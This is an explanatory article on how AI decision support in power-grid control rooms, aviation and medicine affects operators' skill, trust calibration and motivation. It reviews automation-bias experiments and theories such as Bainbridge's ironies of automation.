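# How AI decision support affects human operators' learning, trust and motivation

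## What decision support changes in an operator's work

An AI decision support system gives information or recommendations while a person makes the decision. Power grids, railways, air traffic control and hospitals are introducing these systems to support operators, the trained people responsible for work such as keeping power lines within their limits or rerouting trains around a blocked track. Researchers study whether, over time, operators using AI advice keep learning, whether their trust matches how good the system is, and whether the work stays worth doing for its own sake. The starting point for this research predates modern AI. Bainbridge (1983) quoted a 1975 remark that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust and improve them.

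### A line that will overload tomorrow

A grid control room in the evening gives a concrete case. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, checks the evening before whether the next day's power flows will be safe. Suppose that the operator on duty sees a line that will overload tomorrow afternoon. (Grid companies bear the title "transmission system operator", but the operator in this example is the person at the desk.)

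The overload would occur only if another part of the grid failed. Grid companies follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits even if any single element, such as a line or a transformer, fails. A line's loading is the power flowing through it divided by the most it can carry without overheating, and its N-1 loading is the highest loading that any single failure would cause. If the line can carry 500 megawatts and the worst failure, that of its neighbour, would make it carry 540, its N-1 loading is 540/500, or 108%.

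The operator could pay power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch, but this is expensive. A cheaper remedy is to change how the grid is connected. Inside a substation, lines meet at conductors called busbars. Opening the switch between two busbars, called a coupler, splits the substation electrically and reroutes power. A switching plan lists which couplers to open and when. Operators prefer to leave every coupler closed when feasible. On one real day that Viebahn and colleagues show, this default plan produced overloads for several hours. Switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one time step.

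There is usually no single best plan. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) lists four quantities that TenneT wants to keep low: the worst N-1 loading, the number of open couplers, the number of changes during the day, and the hours spent away from the normal layout. A plan that lowers the loading further may need more switching, and each switching action wears the equipment and carries a small risk of error. Somebody has to decide how much extra switching to accept for a lower loading.

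### Four ways to arrive at a plan

Without AI support, grid engineers draw on experience to explore solutions by hand and check them in simulation, as Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. An operator might guess that opening one coupler will push power onto a northern route, run the simulation, see a different line go over its limit, and try something else. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project of Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), found that manual methods become more complex when two or three switching actions are combined. The first version of TenneT's tool covered nine substations, which gives 9 ways to pick one substation, 36 ways to pick two and 84 ways to pick three. The possible settings of each substation and the choice of hour at which to switch add further combinations.

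When an AI recommends a single plan, the operator can accept, reject or modify it, and can still run it through the simulator. But the operator's task has changed from working out what would fix the problem to judging whether the plan is good enough, and they won't see alternatives unless they look for them. To discourage quick acceptance, designers sometimes add cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as a delay or a required first answer. A plan-first procedure is a demanding version of this, in which the operator commits to their own plan before seeing the AI's. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, suggest something similar for power grids, with operators entering their own remedies and comparing them with the recommended ones. They do not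 specify whether operators would enter their remedies before seeing the AI's, which could matter a good deal.

An AI can also offer several plans. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration assistant that gives the operator a ranked list of switching actions to test in a simulation and choose from. The method of Groeneveld and colleagues computes every plan that no other plan beats on all criteria, so the operator can see the trade-offs. A ranked list still recommends its top option. Evaluative AI instead gives evidence for and against several options without picking one, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues place TenneT's GridOptions tool in this category. In all these versions, the AI takes over generating the options and the operator weighs them.

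At the highest level of automation, the system detects an overload, chooses a plan and carries it out while the operator supervises. Mussi and colleagues describe a range for air traffic control, from "management by consent", where the AI acts once a human approves, to full automation, where people can only revise what the AI has already done. For railways, they describe supervisors who adjust priorities and delay thresholds while the system reschedules the trains. If the system breaks down, the supervisor needs to be able to take over at whatever level of detail the fault requires.

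Engineers often rank decision support on a scale of levels of automation. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, reproduces a version in which the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers many alternatives, at level 3 it prioritises them, and at level 4 it recommends just one. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves, at level 6 the human has limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. Offering several options therefore counts as less automation than offering one, although the software behind it may be more sophisticated.

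The level of automation is a design choice that the algorithm does not determine. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapted an agent trained to run a grid autonomously so that it advises an operator, who confirms each action. Grid designers have so far mostly chosen advice. NESO found that existing switching optimisers remained confined to test environments or limited control-room support. GAIA, a newer system built on language models and described in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), leaves final decisions to human dispatchers. The law also favours keeping humans involved. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) treats human oversight as a condition of complying with the EU AI Act.

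It is less certain how much a system's level of automation tells us about its operator. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models based on such levels may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. One difficulty is that a single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over, for example whether it only flags tomorrow's overload or also proposes a remedy. The US National Academies' research review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that AI that helps people understand events is the most useful kind and the least likely to leave them "out of the loop", meaning too detached from the process to step in well.

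### What the operator needs to know tonight

Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026) applies the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to network operation.

1. Perception: noticing the relevant cues. The operator sees the 108% in tomorrow's forecast and also sees that a nearby line is out for maintenance.
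2. Comprehension: understanding what the cues mean together. Solar parks will produce more than the area uses, and with one line out the surplus has few ways to leave.
3. Projection: foreseeing what comes next. The overload will fade as the sun goes down, and opening a certain coupler before noon will shift the flow onto a line that has room.

A forecast display mainly helps with perception, and a good simulator helps with projection. A bare recommendation can produce a sound decision even if the operator gets no further than perception.

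With decision support, the situation an operator has to keep track of includes the AI itself. According to the National Academies, overseeing an AI system requires knowing its status, how well it is likely to perform and what information it has. For example, if a maintenance crew reported a faulty switch an hour ago, the operator has to know whether that report reached the AI before it computed its plans.

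### Learning, appropriate trust and intrinsic motivation

Situation awareness concerns the current shift, while learning carries over to later ones. An operator who learns gains a better understanding of how the grid behaves and of what the AI can and cannot do. For example, they will remember in March which coupler relieved an overloaded line in January.

The observable sign of learning is unaided performance, which is how well someone does with the AI switched off. Aided performance, how well they do with it on, is a poor substitute because an excellent plan may be entirely the software's work. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, a study of factory work, starts from the observation that high automation improves performance while it functions correctly, but that people can do badly when they have to take over, for instance in detecting defects. For our operator, the test would be an evening's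 planning in a simulator with no AI, compared with the same person's result some months earlier.

The earlier result matters because a weak score can mean either that an operator has lost a skill or that they never acquired it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It can happen to a controller with fifteen years of manual planning, whereas a colleague who joined after the AI arrived may never have learned to plan manually. Both might fail the same test, but the first may need refresher practice and the second needs an apprenticeship. Hamouche and colleagues cover both possibilities when they argue that AI built only to solve the problem allows incidental learning at best and deskills people at worst. Their paper is conceptual, so this claim still needs to be tested.

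Mehrotra (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, treats trust as a belief about how trustworthy a system is, and calls it appropriate when people neither over-trust, which leads to misuse, nor under-trust, which leads to disuse. The belief has to match the system's actual trustworthiness both in general and in the case at hand. For example, Groeneveld and colleagues' optimiser uses a simplified model of power flow. A loading below 100% in that model means that it found no thermal overload for the failures considered, but does not guarantee that voltages will stay within bounds. An operator with appropriate trust would rely on the optimiser to check for thermal overloads in those failures and use another method to check voltages.

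Reliance is what an operator does with the advice, and it can differ from trust. An operator may doubt a plan but follow it because the deadline is near, or trust it fully but still check every line because the rules require it. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with AI help. Explanations directly reduced what the paper calls negative consultations, an outcome concerning how people used the advice, but also raised trust in the AI's competence. The paper describes these as competing effects, and a trust questionnaire alone would have detected only the rise in trust.

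Because beliefs can't be observed directly, the usual sign of appropriate trust is whether an operator follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The overall acceptance rate measures neither. Suppose the AI's plan is sound on 90 evenings out of 100 and flawed on 10. One operator rejects only the 10 flawed plans, while another rejects 10 sound plans and follows all the flawed ones. Both accept 90 plans, but only the first relies on the AI appropriately. Over-reliance often occurs with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Mussi and colleagues describe a power-grid example in which an operator who trusts the AI's recommendations too much neglects a manual intervention on a congested line, and the failure cascades into a widespread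 outage.

Intrinsic motivation is the willingness to do a task because it is interesting or meaningful in itself, not for reward or under pressure. The operator shows it by trying one more variant in the simulator, without being asked, after finding an acceptable plan. Experimenters commonly measure it by observing whether people continue a task when they are free to stop, or by asking them to rate how interesting or enjoyable the work was. But operators have little free choice during a busy night in the control room, and they may rate a tool highly because it gets them home earlier rather than because it makes the work more interesting. Mussi and colleagues link intrinsic motivation to seeing the value and effect of one's own contribution, and warn that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring.

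### Why researchers study the three together

Learning, trust and motivation can affect one another. An operator who understands the grid is better able to spot a flawed plan, so learning supports appropriate trust. An operator who trusts too readily may stop working through alternatives and so learn less. Interest in the work gives operators a reason to explore, and growing competence can make the work more interesting. Buçinca (2024) bases a research plan on that last link, proposing explanations that teach people about their field in order to strengthen their motivation. The same measure could also improve one outcome and worsen another. For example, making operators plan first might keep their skills sharp but annoy them, and a study that measured only skill would not detect the annoyance.

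Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that AI should support learning, appropriate trust and intrinsic motivation as well as decision-making, and that the first version of GridOptions directly addressed only decision-making. Their framework, the article by Mussi and colleagues and the paper by Hamouche and colleagues share several authors and came out of one European project, AI4REALNET, so their agreement is closer to one considered position than to three independent findings.

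### Which evidence answers which question

No single method can show whether the AI has changed our grid operator for better or worse, because each available kind of evidence covers a different part of the question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why would advice weaken or teach an operator, and under what conditions? | Whether this happens, and how strongly |
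| Controlled experiments | Does a particular form of advice cause a change in learning, reliance or motivation? | Whether the result holds for professionals over months and years |
| A control-room design study | Can a company build a tool meant to support operators, and how do they receive it? | What the tool does to their unaided skill, unless someone tests it |
| Before-and-after workplace data | Did professionals' unaided performance change once AI arrived? | Whether the AI caused the change, or something else that happened at the time |
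| Accident reports | How did misplaced reliance or missing skill play out when a system failed? | How often the same habits do no harm |
| Surveys and interviews | What do operators notice, enjoy and worry about? | Whether they judge their own skill correctly |

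## Theories of how advice weakens or teaches the person who receives it

Several theories explain why AI advice might weaken an operator, and others why it might help. Most predate modern AI and come from research on autopilots, factory jobs and classrooms. Each describes a chain of causes, so researchers can test it by looking for an effect that it predicts and competing theories don't.

### Skill fades while the hard cases remain

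The oldest of these theories, from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns automation that runs a process while a person watches. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where computers handled normal running and operators took over when something went wrong.

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, including the cases nobody could specify in advance.
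2. The operator now rarely works through an ordinary case, so skill fades. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and knowledge of how a plant behaves grows only when they act on it and see whether it worked.
3. The operator also knows less about what the plant is doing right now. People who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.
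4. Something happens that the computer can't handle. The operator steps in with a rusty skill and a thin picture of the situation, at a moment that calls for more skill than usual.

Bainbridge thought that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who worked out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through. She saw a similar drawback in watching dials, although operators who receive advice get more practice than those who only watch, because they still make every decision.

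The loss can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would lack. One of her remedies was a short period of hands-on control in every shift. A similar practice could be used to test step 2, with some grid operators planning one evening a week by hand and others never doing so. If, after several years, both groups do equally well in a simulator without AI, then step 2 is wrong, at least for this skill.

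*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extended the argument to AI. One of its five ironies, that AI was still not very intelligent, quickly became outdated. The other four describe problems that grow as AI becomes more capable or more fluent. Endsley also restates what she calls the automation conundrum, which is that the more extensive and reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. Chris Wickens, another human-factors researcher, describes a related "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can make failures in unusual situations more catastrophic.

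A better AI's errors can be harder to notice because they are rarer. Bainbridge held that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The errors may also be subtler. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, point out that a powerful language model's fabrications are sophisticated and harder to detect than the obvious ones a poor model produces. People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for information to judge it by, which Endsley says produces confirmation bias. Feeling unsure of the situation may not reliably prompt operators to look harder when they need to, because people judge their own awareness poorly. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures.

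Rare errors and subtle errors call for different tests and remedies. To test the effect of rarity, an experimenter would plant the same flawed switching plan in a system that errs often and in one that seldom errs, then compare how many operators catch it. To test the effect of subtlety, the experimenter would show operators real errors from a weak and a strong system equally often. Better checking tools should help with subtle errors, whereas rare ones seem to call for drills with planted mistakes. However, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it.

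She also thought that supervising a superior machine was impossible, because if a company installs a computer on the grounds that human judgement isn't good enough, a human has little basis for rejecting its decisions. This objection is strongest where the operator has no independent way to check those decisions. A grid operator can check a proposed plan by simulating it, which takes far less work than searching for the best plan. However, the check covers only what the simulator models, and the operator still has to decide which doubts are worth testing.

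### Learning from one's own attempts

Someone who joined after the AI arrived may have no skill to lose, and may never develop one. Zinsli and colleagues draw on the educational theorist David Kolb, who in 1984 described learning from experience as a cycle. A person has a concrete experience, reflects on it, draws a general idea from it and tests the idea, which produces a new experience. In their method for designing human roles, Zinsli and colleagues rate a task's learning value by how much of this cycle people complete. The value is low if people gain little concrete experience, medium if they form ideas but rarely test them, and high if they can try out in practice what they have learned.

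Manual grid planning takes the operator through a full learning cycle. For example, an operator opens a coupler in the simulator and sees the overload move to a different line. They work out that the northern route was already carrying power from a wind farm, conclude that the coupler helps only on calm days, and try it on the next calm day. An operator given a ready-made plan still sees the plan and its result, but hasn't made a prediction that the result could contradict, so they may not notice that there was something to learn.

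Bainbridge raised a similar doubt about well-designed displays. Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they process its meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking.

When AI takes over one task, people can also get worse at the next. Zinsli and colleagues imagine a heating and ventilation company where AI analyses the data on each building and generates the requirements. The staff still design the systems, but they no longer learn enough about the building to design them well. A grid operator who stops studying forecasts might likewise get worse at judging plans, even if the AI never proposes one.

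If people learn through effort and by testing their own ideas, those who attempt a plan before seeing the AI's should later do better unaided than those who see the AI's plan straight away. A fair comparison would give both groups the same AI plans, explanations and feedback, and the same time on the task. The later test should use unfamiliar grid conditions, because an operator could pass a test on familiar ones by remembering which coupler to open.

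The opposing prediction is that good advice teaches the way a worked example does. A textbook shows a complete solution so that beginners can concentrate on why it works rather than on finding it. With so many combinations of substations to try, a novice could spend an evening on ones that don't work and learn little from them. An AI's plan might also include a combination that none of the operator's colleagues would have thought of.

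Operators can learn from the AI's plan only if it shows its reasoning and they study it. A bare instruction to open two couplers gives the answer without showing how to reach it. Novices should gain the most from seeing the reasoning, and experts should gain little because they already know the common patterns. Researchers could test this by varying the operators' experience and whether they see the AI's plan before or after making their own attempt. If novices learn more by seeing the AI's plan first, requiring operators to plan first would be the wrong design for trainees, even if it kept experienced operators in practice.

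### Trust that stops meeting evidence

Operators cannot check everything, and trust influences what they choose to check. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the intention to rely on the system. That intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator might intend to use an optimiser but not have time to set it up.

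Trust can rest on beliefs about a system's performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the system has done so far, such as its record last winter. Process is how it works, such as the optimiser's simplified model of power flow. Purpose is what its designers built it to do, such as find thermal overloads. A new system has no track record, so early trust often rests on the manual's description of its purpose. Trust based on several of these beliefs tends to be more stable than trust based on only one.

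An operator's trust can be right on average without tracking changes in what the system can do. Lee and See define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity as how closely it attaches to a particular function or moment. If an operator trusts the optimiser as much with six lines out for maintenance as on an ordinary evening, their trust has low specificity over time.

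Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. An operator who relies on a system sees it work and trusts it more. They then monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occasionally occur. The N-1 rule makes this worse for grid operators. A plan that would overload a line after a failure does no visible harm unless that failure happens, and on most days it doesn't. An operator who has stopped simulating the AI's plans could approve flawed ones for months, while each day without trouble seems to confirm that the AI is reliable.

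Distrust can also sustain itself, because someone who distrusts a system doesn't use it and so never sees evidence that might change their mind. Small differences in first impressions can therefore leave two colleagues with very different levels of trust in the same system. This should be less of a problem with advice than with machines that act. Lee and See note that people can observe automation that supplies information without relying on it, but can't see how an automatic pump controller performs unless they let it run the pump. A grid operator who rejects the AI's plan can still simulate it, although few people may bother to test a plan they have already rejected.

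Lee and See also review laboratory work on how trust changes over time. A fault affected trust most right after it occurred, and the effect then decayed exponentially. If half of the remaining effect disappears each week, for example, a sixteenth is left after four weeks. An equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. But trust can respond this way only to faults that the operator notices.

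Self-confidence connects this loop to fading skill. People rely more on automation when they trust it and have little confidence in themselves. Operators who notice their planning skills fading may therefore rely on the AI more, practise less and lose more skill. Those who don't notice may remain confident enough to override the AI but no longer be skilled enough to do it well.

An experimenter could test this account by restoring the missing feedback. They would pick past plans at random, simulate each one under the failures it was supposed to survive, and show operators the results. If missing feedback is the problem, operators who trusted the system too much should then trust it less, and those who trusted it too little should trust it more.

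Checking less may also be sensible. Lee and See mention the view that operators' limited monitoring can be optimal because it balances the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. If careful checking catches 60% of an AI's errors, 1,000 checks catch 30 errors when the AI errs in 5% of cases, but only 12 when it errs in 2%. An operator with other duties would then have good reason to check less. Researchers could distinguish this judgement from complacency by telling operators that the next decisions carry higher stakes or that the AI is outside its usual conditions. Operators who are weighing effort against risk should check more straight away, while complacent ones should carry on as before until they see something go wrong.

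### Autonomy, competence and visible results

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, explains what sustains or weakens interest in a task. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, Ryan and Deci (2000) propose that people need to feel competent, in control of their own actions (autonomy) and connected to others (relatedness). Positive feedback strengthens intrinsic motivation by making people feel competent, but only if they also feel autonomous. Choice and opportunities for self-direction also strengthen intrinsic motivation, while directives, deadlines and imposed goals weaken it.

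According to this theory, the way an AI presents a plan matters as well as the plan's quality. "Open coupler 4 at 10:00" is a directive, but offering the same plan as one of three options gives the operator a choice. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same plan both ways and seeing which operators keep exploring alternatives after the task is finished. The theory also implies that praise can't make up for a lack of choice, so telling operators that they approved excellent plans shouldn't make the work more interesting if they felt they had no real option to refuse.

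These principles apply only to activities that people find interesting. Copying numbers from one screen to another is not very interesting, so an AI that takes it over removes little intrinsic motivation and may leave time for better work. The same AI would do more harm by taking over the search for a clever switching plan, if the operator enjoys that part.

Self-determination theory also distinguishes doing a task because it is interesting (intrinsic motivation) from doing it, even if it is dull, because one believes it matters (identified regulation). Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-determination theory in the workplace*, report meta-analytic findings that intrinsic motivation explains more of the variation in almost every work outcome than other kinds of motivation do. The exception is performance, which identified regulation explains better. An operator bored by reviewing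 AI plans might therefore still review them carefully because a blackout would hurt people. Lost enjoyment would then reduce wellbeing or increase staff turnover before it reduced the quality of decisions.

The job characteristics model looks at the job itself. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, argue that people motivate themselves when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about. Three features of a job make it meaningful: using a variety of skills, completing a whole piece of work (task identity) and affecting other people (task significance). Autonomy makes workers feel responsible for the result, and feedback tells them how well they did. The model combines the five in one score:

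Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Invented ratings from 1 to 7 illustrate this. A grid operator who plans by hand might rate the three meaningfulness features 6 each, autonomy 6 and feedback 5, for a score of 6 × 6 × 5 = 180. If an AI then supplies one finished plan each evening, significance stays at 6 because a reliable power supply matters as much as before, but variety, identity and autonomy each fall to 3. The meaningfulness features now average 4, so the score drops to 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. If the AI instead tests the operator's own ideas and immediately shows their effects, the ratings might be 4 for variety, 5 for identity, and 6 each for significance, autonomy and feedback, which gives 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 again. Later research has not supported multiplying the ratings, so the direction of these changes is more credible than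 their size.

Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs. The score correlated at 0.48 with internal motivation, which is how much employees felt good about doing the job well and bad about doing it poorly. Its correlation with supervisors' ratings of their work was only 0.24. The first figure may have been inflated because employees described their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire. A survey at one point in time also can't show that the job caused the motivation. The model also predicts that people with a strong need for personal growth respond more to a rich job, so the same tool could frustrate one operator and suit another.

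Older work gives some support to both the pessimistic and the optimistic view. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She called the job of monitoring without skill "very boring but very responsible". But she also cited a preliminary study in which operators reported a greater feeling of achievement when their process was more controllable or their activities were more varied. Controllability was associated with lower stress, whether people or adequate automation provided it. Automation that makes a process easier to control might therefore do little harm to motivation if the operator still has varied work.

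### Relief from overload, and skills nobody needs

Advice could also give operators time to think. In studies that Bainbridge reviews, people controlled a simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots using an autopilot reported less planning in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. They reported more planning in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think ahead.

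The effect of advice may depend on workload. On a quiet evening, an AI plan replaces thinking that the operator had time to do. During a storm with several power lines out, it might free the operator to consider what could fail next. An experiment would need to test advice at both low and high workload to detect both the lost practice and this benefit.

Computer aid doesn't always lighten the work, even when operators are busy. Bainbridge mentions a study in which it made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A plan-first procedure could have the same drawback on a busy night. She also quotes an observation that people left most of the work to the computer when their workload was light and overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy. If grid operators do the same, they'll accept advice in quiet periods,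 when they most need practice, and reject it more often in busy periods, when they most need help.

A lost skill may also not matter. Bainbridge accepted that machines should do some jobs. If shutting down a process is simple and cheap, it can be done automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, no human could respond in time, so the response must be automatic and reliable. In either case, operators don't need to be able to work out a response over twenty minutes.

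A power grid is harder to hand over to a machine, because shutting it down is the outcome operators are trying to prevent. But operators might still be able to do without part of the skill, such as searching through combinations of couplers, if they can tell whether a plan is safe. Bainbridge's account suggests that they need to make plans to judge them well, because they learn how the system behaves by acting on it. Researchers could test this by checking whether operators who have stopped making plans catch fewer flawed ones than operators who still make them.

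### An illustration with 1,000 decisions

A calculation with invented numbers shows how results can improve while skill falls. An AI advises on 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, and the operator catches only some of these errors. For simplicity, this ignores wrong overrides, where the operator replaces good advice with a worse decision.

| Situation | AI errors | Share the operator catches | Errors that get through |
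|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled operator, original AI | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Less skilled operator, original AI | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| Less skilled operator, better AI | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Skilled operator, better AI | 20 | 60% | 8 |

If the operator's skill falls and the AI stays the same, the errors that get through rise from 20 to 35. If the AI then improves so that it errs only 20 times, they drop to 14, which is fewer than at the start. The company's records would show this as an improvement, even though an operator who had kept their skill would have let only 8 errors through with the better AI. The loss of skill still accounts for 6 of the 14 errors.

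The last row may be too optimistic. If the better AI's errors are also subtler, as Zinsli and colleagues expect, even a skilled operator might catch fewer than 60% of them. For the same reason, a fall in the share caught doesn't prove the operator has lost skill. To test for lost skill, researchers would have to give operators the same errors before and after the change.

The table also leaves out decisions made when the AI is unavailable. Suppose the operator makes another 40 decisions during outages. Working alone, they used to get 10% of these wrong (4 errors) and now get 25% wrong (10 errors). Total errors are then 20 + 4 = 24 at the start and 14 + 10 = 24 now, so there is no overall improvement. With more outages, or harder decisions during them, the company would be worse off than before, but an audit of only the aided decisions would still show errors falling from 20 to 14.

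## Experiments on trust and on following wrong advice

The calculation with 1,000 decisions used invented figures for the share of AI errors that an operator catches. Experimenters estimate this share by deliberately giving people wrong advice and recording how they respond. Many of these experiments recruit online volunteers for small made-up tasks, but several have tested radiologists and other doctors.

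### Counting good and bad changes of mind

A final answer doesn't show whether the advice changed it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again, a procedure borrowed from research on human advisers. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and compute two ratios:

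- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people correct after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that people keep after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A low first ratio means under-reliance, and a low second ratio means over-reliance. Suppose two grid operators each judge 100 forecasts and say whether each day will bring an overload.

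| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Operator A ends up right | Operator B ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Operator A's relative AI reliance is 21/30 = 0.70 and relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. Operator B's scores are 0.90 and 1.00. Yet both operators' final answers match the AI's in 87 cases (50 + 21 + 6 + 10 for A and 50 + 27 + 0 + 10 for B). Neither the agreement rate nor the acceptance rate shows that A wrongly rejected the advice 9 times and wrongly followed it 6 times.

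Separating agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice helps, but it does not show whether the advice changed the operator's answer. Operator A agrees with 71 of the AI's 80 right answers, but in 50 of those cases A had already reached the same answer. A also agrees with 16 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, but in 10 of those cases A had made the same mistake alone, so the advice did not mislead A.

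Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Operator A's reliance doesn't meet this standard, because A is right 75 times with advice and 60 times without it, but the AI alone would have been right 80 times. Operator B's does, with 87 right answers. They also point out that people can catch an error only if something distinguishes it from a right answer. If an AI's errors are random, the best policy is always to follow the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average, and the operator is then not to blame for low relative self-reliance.

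Both ratios count every mistake equally, but some mistakes in a control room are much more serious than others. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose measuring the reward a team loses compared with the best possible decisions. If a missed overload reduces the reward by 50 units and an unnecessary remedy reduces it by 1, an operator who misses one overload loses more than a colleague who orders ten unnecessary remedies. However, the loss also grows when the person and the AI are both wrong, so this measure mixes misplaced trust with lack of knowledge.

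Asking operators for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so the two-step procedure may reduce the over-reliance it is meant to measure. Operators who see the AI's plan straight away might follow wrong advice more often than these ratios suggest.

### Radiologists and other doctors given wrong advice

The best-known experiment with professionals is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

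| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced readers correctly rated two or three of the 12 images with wrong suggestions, while very experienced readers correctly rated five or six. The 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

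These differences overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions because they also include the help that right suggestions gave. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion. The radiologists' unaided accuracy presumably lay between the two columns, but the comparison can't show where.

A later type of experiment fills this gap by having the same people read the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) in 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing one. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed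 at 19. This supports the finding that novices are more easily misled, but unlike in Dratsch and colleagues' study, the experts weren't swayed. With so few readers at each level, one or two experts who were unusually resistant to the AI's advice could account for that difference.

An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. For a grid operator, the equivalent would be looking less carefully at a line because a forecast tool didn't highlight it.

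Language models can also mislead doctors, including those who have learned about the models' weaknesses. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. For three of the six case descriptions, one group received deliberately wrong model advice and the other received unaltered advice. The group with the wrong advice reasoned less accurately, although the physicians were free not to consult the model. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a larger simulated study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below what people achieved without it.

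It is less clear that the AI is to blame for this. In an experiment Sánchez also cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. So the problem may lie in how people take advice when they're unsure, and some of it existed before AI. AI changes how often people receive advice and how uniform it is. A flawed optimiser could give the same bad advice to every operator on every shift, not just to the people one colleague talks to.

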